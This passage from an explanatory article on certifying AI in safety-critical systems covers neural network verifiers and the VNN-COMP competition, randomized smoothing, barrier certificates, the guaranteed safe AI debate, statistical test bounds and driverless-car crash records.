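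The fastest current tools rely on better bounds. In the small example, the second neuron's input z = 2x − 1 runs from −0.2 to 0.2. The straight line (z + 0.2)/2 lies on or above ReLU(z) throughout that range, and it simplifies to x − 0.4. Since ReLU(x) = x here,

f(x) ≥ x − (x − 0.4) = 0.4

This proves the claim without any split, and 0.4 is the exact minimum. Linear bounds succeed where intervals failed because they account for both terms depending on the same x.

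In a larger network, the small gaps between the lines and the true functions add up from layer to layer, so tools combine linear bounds with splitting. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes one such tool, α,β-CROWN, which calculates a linear lower bound over a box of inputs, finds that bound's minimum, and splits the box if the result is inconclusive. The bounds tighten as the boxes shrink. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, which is the main reason these tools are so much faster than Reluplex.

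### How far the tools have come

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN won by settling 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to another 1,182. The table shows its results on a selection of the tests. Where the proposers set no uniform time limit, the table gives an average based on the total time allowed.

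| Network | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | about 90 s | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
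| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification of ACAS Xu has improved considerably. Three tools solved each of the 186 problems within the time limit of about two minutes, and one of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Verification often shows that a property is false, as it did here with 47 counterexamples.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN answered every question about it and left more than a third of the transformer questions open. Difficulty depends more on how large the set of inputs is, how many neurons can switch within it, and what kinds of function the network contains. For example, some of the VGGNet-16 questions allowed only a single pixel to change. Proposers also removed easy questions from the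 transformer and CIFAR-100 tests, so the percentages are not success rates for typical networks of these sizes.

The traffic sign result is the most relevant to certifying a sign detector. These networks have most of their weights restricted to +1 and −1 to save computing power, and the proposers asked whether small changes to the pixels could alter the answer for nine German road signs. No tool proved in any case that the answer would stay the same, and α,β-CROWN found pixel changes that altered it in 80% of the cases.

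The competition also shows that verifiers make mistakes. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but eight of the 13 tools incurred at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. Agate had 955 penalties, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94. The winner had one, on a test that its developers had designed to contain hard-to-find counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

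An absence of penalties is limited evidence that a tool's proofs are correct, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool named ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. The result may be genuine, but the proposers had removed most properties with known counterexamples and no tool found one in the rest, so a program that always answered "proved" would have got the same score.

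### Solvers that hand over their proofs

Verifying the verifier itself is possible in principle, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this close to infeasible for a mature tool, which is a large program spread over several libraries and platforms. The alternative is to make the tool write out a proof each time it runs and check that proof.

Isac and colleagues were the first to do this for a solver that splits neurons, adding the feature to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. They illustrate it on a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons in a row. The first neuron receives x₁ − x₂, and the second receives −2 times the first neuron's output. The question is whether the final output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1.

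The proof is a tree that splits first on whether the first neuron is active and then, if it is, on whether the second one is. Each of the three branches ends in a contradiction. When both neurons are active, the second neuron's input equals −2x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most −4 + 2 = −2, but an active neuron needs an input of at least 0. The certificate for this branch is a short list of the multiples of the network's equations that add up to the contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a list exists whenever linear constraints have no solution. The checker does the additions and confirms that the splits cover every case.

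For ACAS Xu, writing the proofs added 5.7% to the solver's running time on average, and checking a proof was usually considerably faster than finding it. The method succeeded in almost all cases.

Proof size is a bigger obstacle. A proof contains an entry for every split, and the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). Removing unnecessary steps shortened proofs by 37% to 82% and checking times by 30% to 88% in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), but it doesn't change the exponential growth.

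The checker has to be trustworthy too. Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that used rounded arithmetic, so it could in principle accept a proof that exact arithmetic would reject. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and a formal proof that the replacement is sound. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) expresses certificates as exact fractions to avoid rounding. With a checker like this, an authority could accept a solver's output without trusting the solver.

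Most verification results still come without a proof. VNN-COMP does not require one when a tool reports that a property holds, though Ladner and colleagues name such a requirement as a long-term goal. *TorchLean* (2026) can check some certificates in the theorem prover Lean, but its full version of α,β-CROWN is unfinished. Proof checking is therefore most mature for methods like Marabou's and less mature for those the fastest tools use.

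### Randomized smoothing

Exact methods scale poorly to large image networks. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), uses only the network's outputs. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each and returns the most common answer.

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then no change to the image smaller than the following radius can alter the new classifier's answer:

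R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the leading answer can't lose many votes, whatever function the network computes.

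Suppose a sign detector has two possible answers, pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p_A is 0.99. Then p_B is 0.01 and R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. An attacker staying within R could change a single pixel value by more than half its range. If the attacker instead changed all 49,152 values of a 128 by 128 colour image equally, each could change by only about 0.0026, which is less than one of the usual 256 brightness steps.

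The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody knows p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to estimate a lower bound on it with 99.9% confidence. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that unlucky sampling produced a radius that is too large, not the chance that an attack succeeds, because a correct radius rules out every attack within it. A manufacturer that certified 10,000 images this way should allow for about ten invalid certificates.

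On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their classifier was correct and had a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of the test images. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an aircraft would have to run the network on many noisy copies of every camera image, with only about a second to find the sign. An auditor can repeat the sampling with fresh noise, but cannot check the result the way one checks a proof tree.

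### Barrier certificates

The methods so far apply to a single calculation by one network, but a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. Julian's proofs about collision avoidance, described earlier, followed every possible encounter forward in time. A barrier certificate avoids the need to trace each encounter by using a single function that separates the states a system can reach from those it must never enter.

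Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced the idea in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). Suppose the state s of a system (its position, speed and so on) changes according to ds/dt = F(s), where F includes the controller. A function B is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions:

1. B(s) ≤ 0 for every possible starting state.
2. B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
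3. B never increases as the system moves, which means that ∇B(s) · F(s) ≤ 0 in every state.

Every trajectory starts with B at zero or below. Since B can't increase along a trajectory, it never rises above zero. B is above zero in every unsafe state, so no trajectory reaches an unsafe state. The argument covers all trajectories for unlimited time, without calculating any of them.

The aircraft braking system provides an example. Let d be the distance to the No Entry sign and v the speed, and assume that the aircraft brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Passing the sign is unsafe. A suitable function is the stopping distance minus the distance left:

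B = v²/12 − d

If braking starts with enough room, B is at most 0, which satisfies the first condition. Beyond the sign, d is negative and B is positive, which satisfies the second. The third holds because the speed falls at 6 metres per second squared and the distance falls at v metres per second, so B changes at a rate of (v/6)(−6) + v = 0 and stays constant. An aircraft that starts braking at 30 knots with 25 metres left has a B of about −5, so it stops about 5 metres before the sign.

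Engineers can find B by hand for a system this simple. For harder ones, researchers train a second neural network to act as B, penalising it wherever a sampled state violates a condition, until none do. The trained network is only a candidate, because states between the samples could still violate a condition. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) notes that such a learned function is itself unverified. A verifier then has to check the conditions over the whole range of states. If it finds a counterexample, the researchers can add it to the training data and try again.

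The safety certificates row in the table above comes from cersyve, a test of this kind. It combines the candidate certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into one network, so that ordinary verifiers can examine them together. The systems have between two and six state variables. The tools check whether every state the candidate treats as safe satisfies the safety constraints, and whether the system can leave that region. Three tools settled all 12 questions, and six of the candidates failed. Training alone evidently doesn't guarantee a valid certificate, but for systems this small a verifier can identify the valid ones within minutes.

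### What a valid proof leaves out

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular image do not change the network's answer. This property is attractive because it requires no definition of a sign or a pedestrian, but it also doesn't require the answer to be right, so a network that reports "no sign" for every image is robust. The proof also covers only the neighbourhood of the chosen image, and the next image from the aircraft's camera will almost certainly fall outside it.

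These neighbourhoods can be very small in physical terms. One VNN-COMP test, MetaRoom, uses camera movements instead of abstract pixel changes, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the test's 100 properties. The proposers give 0.00025 degrees and a hundredth of a millimetre as examples of the permitted movements. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers that distance in less than a microsecond.

Some researchers try to define correct perception by adding a second network that generates images. In one test, LinearizeNN, the inputs are a taxiing aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers representing variations in the surroundings. A generator turns these inputs into a picture of the taxiway, and the controller steers by the picture. The verifier can then work with positions and headings instead of pixels, and nine tools settled all 60 questions. The proofs cover only pictures that the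 generator can draw, which excludes a wet taxiway at dusk if it never learned to draw one.

Proofs about controllers depend in the same way on the equations of motion, which engineers call the plant model. If a wet surface halved the braking aircraft's deceleration, B would rise at a rate of v/2 and the third condition would fail. The aircraft that started braking 25 metres from the sign would overshoot it by about 15 metres, despite having a valid certificate for a dry surface. In a VNN-COMP test on the stability of a small drone, the plant model is itself a neural network that the proposers trained to approximate the drone's motion. Two tools settled all 80 questions, but every proof they produced is about the approximation.

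Another gap arises because mathematical proofs usually assume exact real-number arithmetic, while computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Doing the subtraction first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two computers that add a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get different results. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues exploited such errors to build networks that a supposedly complete verifier certified as robust even though attacks on them succeeded.

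Rounding is a problem for VNN-COMP every year. For 2026 the organisers fixed the exact software that evaluates counterexamples, and allowed an error of up to 0.0001 in a network's outputs without penalty. They concede that an input very close to the boundary may still count as a counterexample on one implementation but not another. PyRAT's bounds account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Spec2Weights* (2026) sets out conditions under which a 32-bit network gives exactly the same results as its mathematical ideal, whatever the order of addition. Its examples are small networks with narrow tasks, such as converting the Roman numerals from 1 to 3,999. Outside its proven domain, such a network gives wrong answers without warning.

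Rounding matters even more when developers convert a network to 8-bit integers for an onboard computer. The converted network is a different function, so they must either verify it directly or prove a limit on how far its outputs can differ from the original's. Retraining also changes the function, so developers must then redo every proof.

Verification is also difficult to scale. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include results for six such classifiers. One classified 57% of small photographs correctly, and was both correct and provably robust on 35% when each pixel value could change by 8 steps out of 255. At 2 steps, a network of the same design reached 84% and 66%. Even for these networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring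 Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that applying formal verification directly to the large general-purpose models now used in robots and vehicles raises severe problems of both scale and specification. They recommend proving properties of smaller components and of the interfaces around the large model.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" debate

Some researchers want to make proof the basis of AI safety in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a safety-critical AI system should come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a proof certificate showing that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The paper's 17 authors include Clark Barrett,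 who also worked on Reluplex and on proof production for Marabou.

The braking example has the same structure on a small scale. The equations for speed and distance are the world model, "never pass the sign" is the specification, and a verifier checks the three conditions on B. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this to much more capable systems in much more complex surroundings, and they expect AI tools to help write the models and find the proofs. People would have to trust the checker and examine the model and the specification, but they wouldn't have to understand the AI system itself.

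Dickson made the most detailed case against such plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols and yields a strong guarantee about the world only if its model and measurements are accurate enough. For the threats that worry people most, such as an AI system helping to create a dangerous pathogen, he argues that the biology is far too complicated to model that accurately. He doubts that AI tools will soon change this, because the obstacle is a lack of knowledge about the world, not a lack of skill at proving theorems. He adds that somebody would have to inspect the physical equipment to confirm that it matches the proof. Hatfield-Dodds raised related objections in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024).

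Ammann, one of the 17 authors, replied to both critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), arguing in part that the proposal never offered certainty about the world, since every guarantee is relative to a stated world model. The original paper also allows for deliberately cautious models, which can give a range of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction, or an upper bound on the probability of harm. During operation, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand over to a simpler fallback if they diverge. Engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, and writing a model down at least lets other people criticise it.

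The braking example gives both sides some support. Suppose the engineers replace the fixed deceleration of 6 with "at least 3" and use B = v²/6 − d. B never increases under any deceleration of 3 or more, so the certificate covers both wet and dry surfaces. But the aircraft must then start braking about 40 metres before the sign, and the design's detection distance doesn't leave quite enough room for that after the pilot's reaction time. An attempt to prove the whole system safe would therefore fail, and because the proof requires written assumptions, the failure would reveal the mistaken requirement. No amount of testing against that requirement would have revealed it.

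Cautious models work here because the uncertainty comes down to one number with a plausible lower limit. It is much harder to put a useful limit on what pedestrians will do, or to list every object a camera could mistake for a sign. If the model allows for anything, only a vehicle that never moves can be proved safe. The case for the programme is therefore strongest for machines with well-understood physics and a short list of hazards, and weakest for the open-ended systems that motivated it. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), for example, combines proofs about some components with simulated tests that give probabilistic evidence about the others.

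Even in the braking example, the lower limit of 3 on deceleration is assumed rather than proved. Ice, standing water or worn tyres could push the deceleration below it. Someone has to measure how aircraft brake on real taxiways and decide how many measurements are enough.

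## Statistics from tests and from service

How many measurements are enough depends on how rare the failure has to be. Suppose engineers test the aircraft braking system on n approaches to a No Entry sign and it never fails. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of getting through one approach is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)^n. A high p would make a clean run very unlikely, so statisticians usually reject any value of p that gives a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest p that survives satisfies

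(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so taking logarithms gives np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. With 95% confidence, then,

p ≤ 3/n

After 300 approaches without a failure, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%. One failure in n approaches raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

The usual target for a catastrophic failure on a large airliner is at most one in a billion flight hours. By this formula, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years. Manufacturers therefore calculate the rate from the measured failure rates of redundant hardware instead of demonstrating it in flight. The calculation excludes ordinary software.

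Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, did the same calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse, its operator needs 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

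A fleet only slightly safer than human drivers would probably fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing. One ten times as safe would pass about three times in four. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes on the order of 10 billion miles.

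*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) states that 7.14 million miles without a death give an upper bound of 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles, which would be well below the human rate. The formula actually gives 42, which is far above the human rate, so those miles do not show that the system causes fewer deaths per mile than human drivers.

The bound also assumes independent trials, representative conditions and an unchanged system, but real tests often violate these assumptions. Three hundred approaches to the same sign on one afternoon are closer to a single trial. A clean record in Phoenix is very weak evidence of how the system will perform in Boston snow. If the team retrains the network after 200 approaches, the count strictly restarts from zero.

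### From a hazard to a detection rate

The braking system has a much easier target than one in a billion, because the pilot also watches for the signs. Pai uses the original safety assessment, which rates a missing or false alert as a minor hazard and allows one per 1,000 flight hours. In a fault tree, which breaks a failure down into its possible causes, the part of this allowance assigned to signs that the detector misses is 4 in 10,000 flights. An aircraft meets two of the signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

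This is the target for the whole learned component, including the counting rule, and Pai still has to convert it into a target for the network. The rule confirms a sign if at least six of the twelve images are detections. The component therefore fails if the network misses seven or more. If it misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

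where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The result is very sensitive to p:

| Images missed | Signs missed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 2 million |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 12.4% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 260 |

The target of 1 in 5,000 corresponds to a miss rate of 12.4%, and Pai requires at most 10% to leave a margin. (The original design by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues used a different formula and accepted a miss rate of 19%, with five detections enough to confirm. By Pai's formula that combination would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the target.)

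The team then has to measure the miss rate accurately enough to tell 10% from 12.4%. Pai allows an error of half the difference, or 1.2 percentage points, and a 0.1% chance of exceeding it. Hoeffding's inequality requires 26,393 independent test images for this, which is manageable for a safety target.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Suppose two networks each miss the sign in 10% of images. The first misses at random, so it fails to confirm one sign in 20,000. The second detects clean signs in every image but never detects dirty ones. If one sign in ten is dirty, it fails on 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target. Per-image accuracy can't distinguish the two networks, and a real one probably lies somewhere between them, because twelve images taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light.

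Plain accuracy is an even worse measure. If only 1% of the camera's images contain a sign, a network that always outputs "no sign" is 99% accurate. Pai avoids this problem by counting misses only among images that contain a sign.

Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are correlated, uses the formula only to set requirements, and says that engineers must verify them on realistic, correlated data. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the hazard target "by construction". That is true of the full set, which includes the original limit on missed signs, but the second network shows that the per-image requirement isn't sufficient by itself. The team must also test complete approaches. By the 3/n rule, it needs 15,000 of them without a missed sign, at different signs and in different conditions, and more if any fail.

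Independence matters even more on a pilotless aircraft. If a missed sign could be catastrophic and the target were one in a billion, a network that misses 2% of images would satisfy the formula. That result isn't credible, because if glare or snow makes just one sign in 10,000 invisible to the network, the failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, whatever the formula gives.

Pai also leaves out false alarms and says the resulting requirements are too optimistic. Requiring fewer detections would catch more signs but also produce more alerts on empty taxiways.

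### Getting more from fewer tests

Most miles are uneventful, so engineers can save a great deal of testing by covering only the situations that matter. In scenario-based testing, for which ISO 34502 sets out a framework, they list situations such as a car cutting in or a child stepping out from behind a van, and vary the speeds and distances. Suppose a pedestrian steps out once every 100,000 miles. If a car passes 3,000 tests of this situation, its probability of failing in it is at most 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two figures gives at most one collision of this kind per 100 million miles. For this hazard, the 3,000 tests replace 300 million miles of driving.

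For this to work, the engineers must know how often each situation arises and list every situation that matters. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) warns that scenario tests give less assurance about rare cases, because data on them are scarce. It also warns that manufacturers may tune their vehicles to a known set of tests. Passing those tests would then not show that a vehicle can handle other situations. The report recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the scenarios.

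Importance sampling uses the same idea within a single random test programme. Testers deliberately oversample difficult conditions, then give those results less weight to correct for it. Suppose the sun stands low behind a sign on one approach in 1,000, and the testers use low sun in half of their 2,000 tests. The network fails in 20 of those and in none of the others. Low sun was 500 times as common in the tests as in service, so each failure counts as 1/500. The estimated failure rate is 20 × (1/500) / 2,000, or 1 in 50,000. Ordinary sampling would have produced about two low-sun approaches in 2,000 and very likely no failures. The method also assumes that the testers know which conditions are difficult. If the network also fails on signs that reflect a blue hangar, and the testers almost never draw that case, the estimate will be too low but look precise.

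Developers can also count evidence from before the test. A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for what they already believe about p, then updates it with the new results. In the simplest version, the earlier evidence acts like m additional trials without a failure, and the bound becomes about 3/(n + m). A company whose previous model drove 200 million miles without a death might give those miles half weight. It would then need 175 million more miles instead of 275 million. But somebody has to choose that weight, and the calculation can't show whether it is right. With a target of one in a billion hours, the prior belief would have to supply nearly all of the 3 billion hours, and the test would hardly affect the answer.

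Simulation makes it easier to accumulate test miles. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that estimates a crash rate by generating continuous traffic instead of fixed scenarios. In about 6,000 test runs of the planning software from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, the simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles. The paper's figure for the average human driver is one crash in roughly 540,000 miles. The simulator gave the software the true positions of all surrounding objects, so the result excludes any errors that cameras and neural networks would have added. Some of the crashes may also have happened because the simulated drivers behaved unrealistically.

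A simulated crash rate is therefore useful only with a credibility assessment, in which engineers repeat some of the simulated manoeuvres on a track, compare the measurements, and record the conditions in which the two agree. If the simulated aircraft brakes 5% harder than the real one, its braking distance from 30 knots comes out a metre short, which engineers can detect with a few runs and a measuring tape. Images are harder to check. A rendered picture of a dirty sign can look perfect to a person and still lack some detail that the network relies on, so the team should compare the network's errors on real and simulated pictures of the same scenes. Engineers still have to assume that the agreement extends to conditions they didn't check, which are often the dangerous ones that led them to use a simulator.

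### Combining results from components

Vin and colleagues reduce testing in a different way with their tool ScenicProver. The user divides a system into components and states what each one guarantees and under which assumptions. The evidence for a guarantee can be a proof, a simulated test or a manufacturer's specification. The tool then calculates a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement. If one component works in at least 96% of cases and another in at least 99%, both work in at least 95%, because their failure rates of at most 4% and 1% can at worst add up.

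In their first experiment, Vin and colleagues studied an emergency braking system for a car, which must keep its distance from the car ahead. Radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and the system uses the median of the three. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does the same if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both conditions hold, two of the three estimates are accurate, so the median is accurate too, however wrong the camera is. Vin and colleagues proved this, and their proof covered 35% of the simulated situations, leaving 65% to test.

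After eight hours of simulation, the tool gave a lower bound of 94.59% on the probability that the car kept its distance. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave a bound of 91.55%, which the combined method exceeded in only 15 minutes. The second experiment used a drone flying along a wall in wind, with satellite and visual position estimates. The guarantees covered 53% of situations, and the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. The proofs for the car took significant time to write by hand. An AI coding assistant wrote those for the drone in a few minutes, and an independent proof checker confirmed them.

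The improvement is modest. The largest failure probability consistent with the evidence fell by about a third for the car and by half for the drone, roughly in line with the share of situations that no longer needed testing. Reaching one in a billion this way would require guarantees for almost all situations. The 94.59% depends on untested assumptions: that the sensor makers' specifications are correct, that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time, and that errors in different pieces of evidence are uncorrelated. The simulated camera returned the true distance plus a little random noise, so no neural network processed any images. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

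### Crash records of driverless fleets

Service records avoid the problem of realism because they come from driving on real roads. They come too late for the first certificate, but they can support later ones. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has by far the largest published record. Its cars have driven without a human driver in Phoenix since 2020 and have expanded to several other cities.

The newest independent analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint that has not completed peer review. In those years, operators had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, whereas police never hear about more than half of all crashes between human drivers. The researchers therefore read the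 operators' descriptions of 977 incidents. They discarded about a quarter, such as those in which a parking barrier hit a car, and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police for each of the rest. They judged 22% to be certainly or possibly serious enough.

For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag reports 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles for human drivers in the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. If the 64 crashes are treated as a random count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the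 human rate, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would have two or three crashes.

The largest peer-reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* puts the biggest reduction, in collisions between vehicles at intersections, at 96%. The reduction was 92% for crashes with pedestrians and 82% for those with cyclists and motorcyclists.

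Waymo's own figures cover 271 million miles in five metropolitan areas through the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction for each kind of crash and the number of crashes avoided, so approximate crash counts can be calculated. The intervals below account only for random variation in Waymo's crash counts and treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Crashes involving | Expected at human rate | Recorded | Reduction | 95% interval |
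|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79–84% |

These counts include crashes that other people caused, so they are a severe test of the cars. Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

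Analyses using different methods and data thus find that Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do on the same kinds of street. This agreement matters more than the exact percentage, because much of the human benchmark is estimated.

### What the critics dispute

Some critics, such as Hughes (2026), object to the data. The headline of *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* adds that one has to "squint real hard" to see it. The IIHS result rests on personal judgement about descriptions that the operators wrote. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to the federal reports and found that such descriptions often omit important facts. In 46% of the crashes for which the form named a police agency, the description didn't mention the police and the model classified the crash as one where nobody would have called them. But only a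 very large error would reverse the finding. If Teoh and colleagues had missed as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human one.

Jang's analysis also needs no mileage, because it compares the mix of crash types instead of their frequency, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was at most 56% as large. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars ran into another vehicle 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. These results fit the reductions that Kusano and colleagues found, although the share for turning crashes depends heavily on how the language model coded the crashes.

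A stronger objection is that driverless cars have fewer injuries partly because they often carry no passengers. Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, which accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Fewer injuries are still a benefit, but better driving doesn't explain all of the reduction. Airbag deployments depend less on who is in the car, and Waymo's figures show the same 82% reduction for them.

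Other critics accept the numbers but question the human standard they are compared with. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline. Average human driving includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a sober professional taxi driver would be a harder comparison. The choice of baseline matters even more for Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a person must supervise. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that Tesla's claim of being about seven times safer than an average driver compares its cars with many older ones that lack modern safety technology. Some of the system's safety record is also due to the supervising driver.

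An average can hide groups or conditions with worse results. The International Transport Forum therefore wants regulators to compare like with like and to examine how risk shifts between groups of people. Jang cites a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched 2,100 crashes of automated and partly automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles did better in most conditions, but their crashes were about five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. The study mixes robotaxis with ordinary cars that have driver assistance, so it doesn't contradict Waymo's record. A certificate that covers night and day should still report dawn separately.

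The crash rates for driverless cars also all come from one company, which drove on city streets it had mapped in advance. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to the vehicles they studied. Most other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Two earlier programmes each closed after a single crash. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's driverless car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

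### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports up to December 2024. By the 3/n rule, 50 million miles without a death show only that the death rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, about five times the human rate. The IIHS record is therefore compatible with a death rate lower than that of human drivers or several times higher.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles, close to the 275 million without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but its cars had been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several vehicles stopped at a junction in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after running into the back of another Waymo. Excluding crashes in which another vehicle struck the Waymo would require a judgement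 about fault, and the human rate includes deaths in such crashes. Even if these were the only two deaths, the upper bound would be about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate. That human rate is an imperfect benchmark because it is a national figure that includes rural highways, where Waymo's cars have hardly driven.

Serious injuries provide better evidence, because human drivers would have caused about 58 serious-injury crashes over the same distance. Drawing conclusions about deaths from these crashes requires assuming that serious crashes are fatal about as often with driverless cars as with human drivers. This is plausible for ordinary collisions at city speeds, but less certain for failures that human drivers don't have, such as when the Cruise car didn't detect that someone was underneath it.

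### The software changed while the miles accumulated

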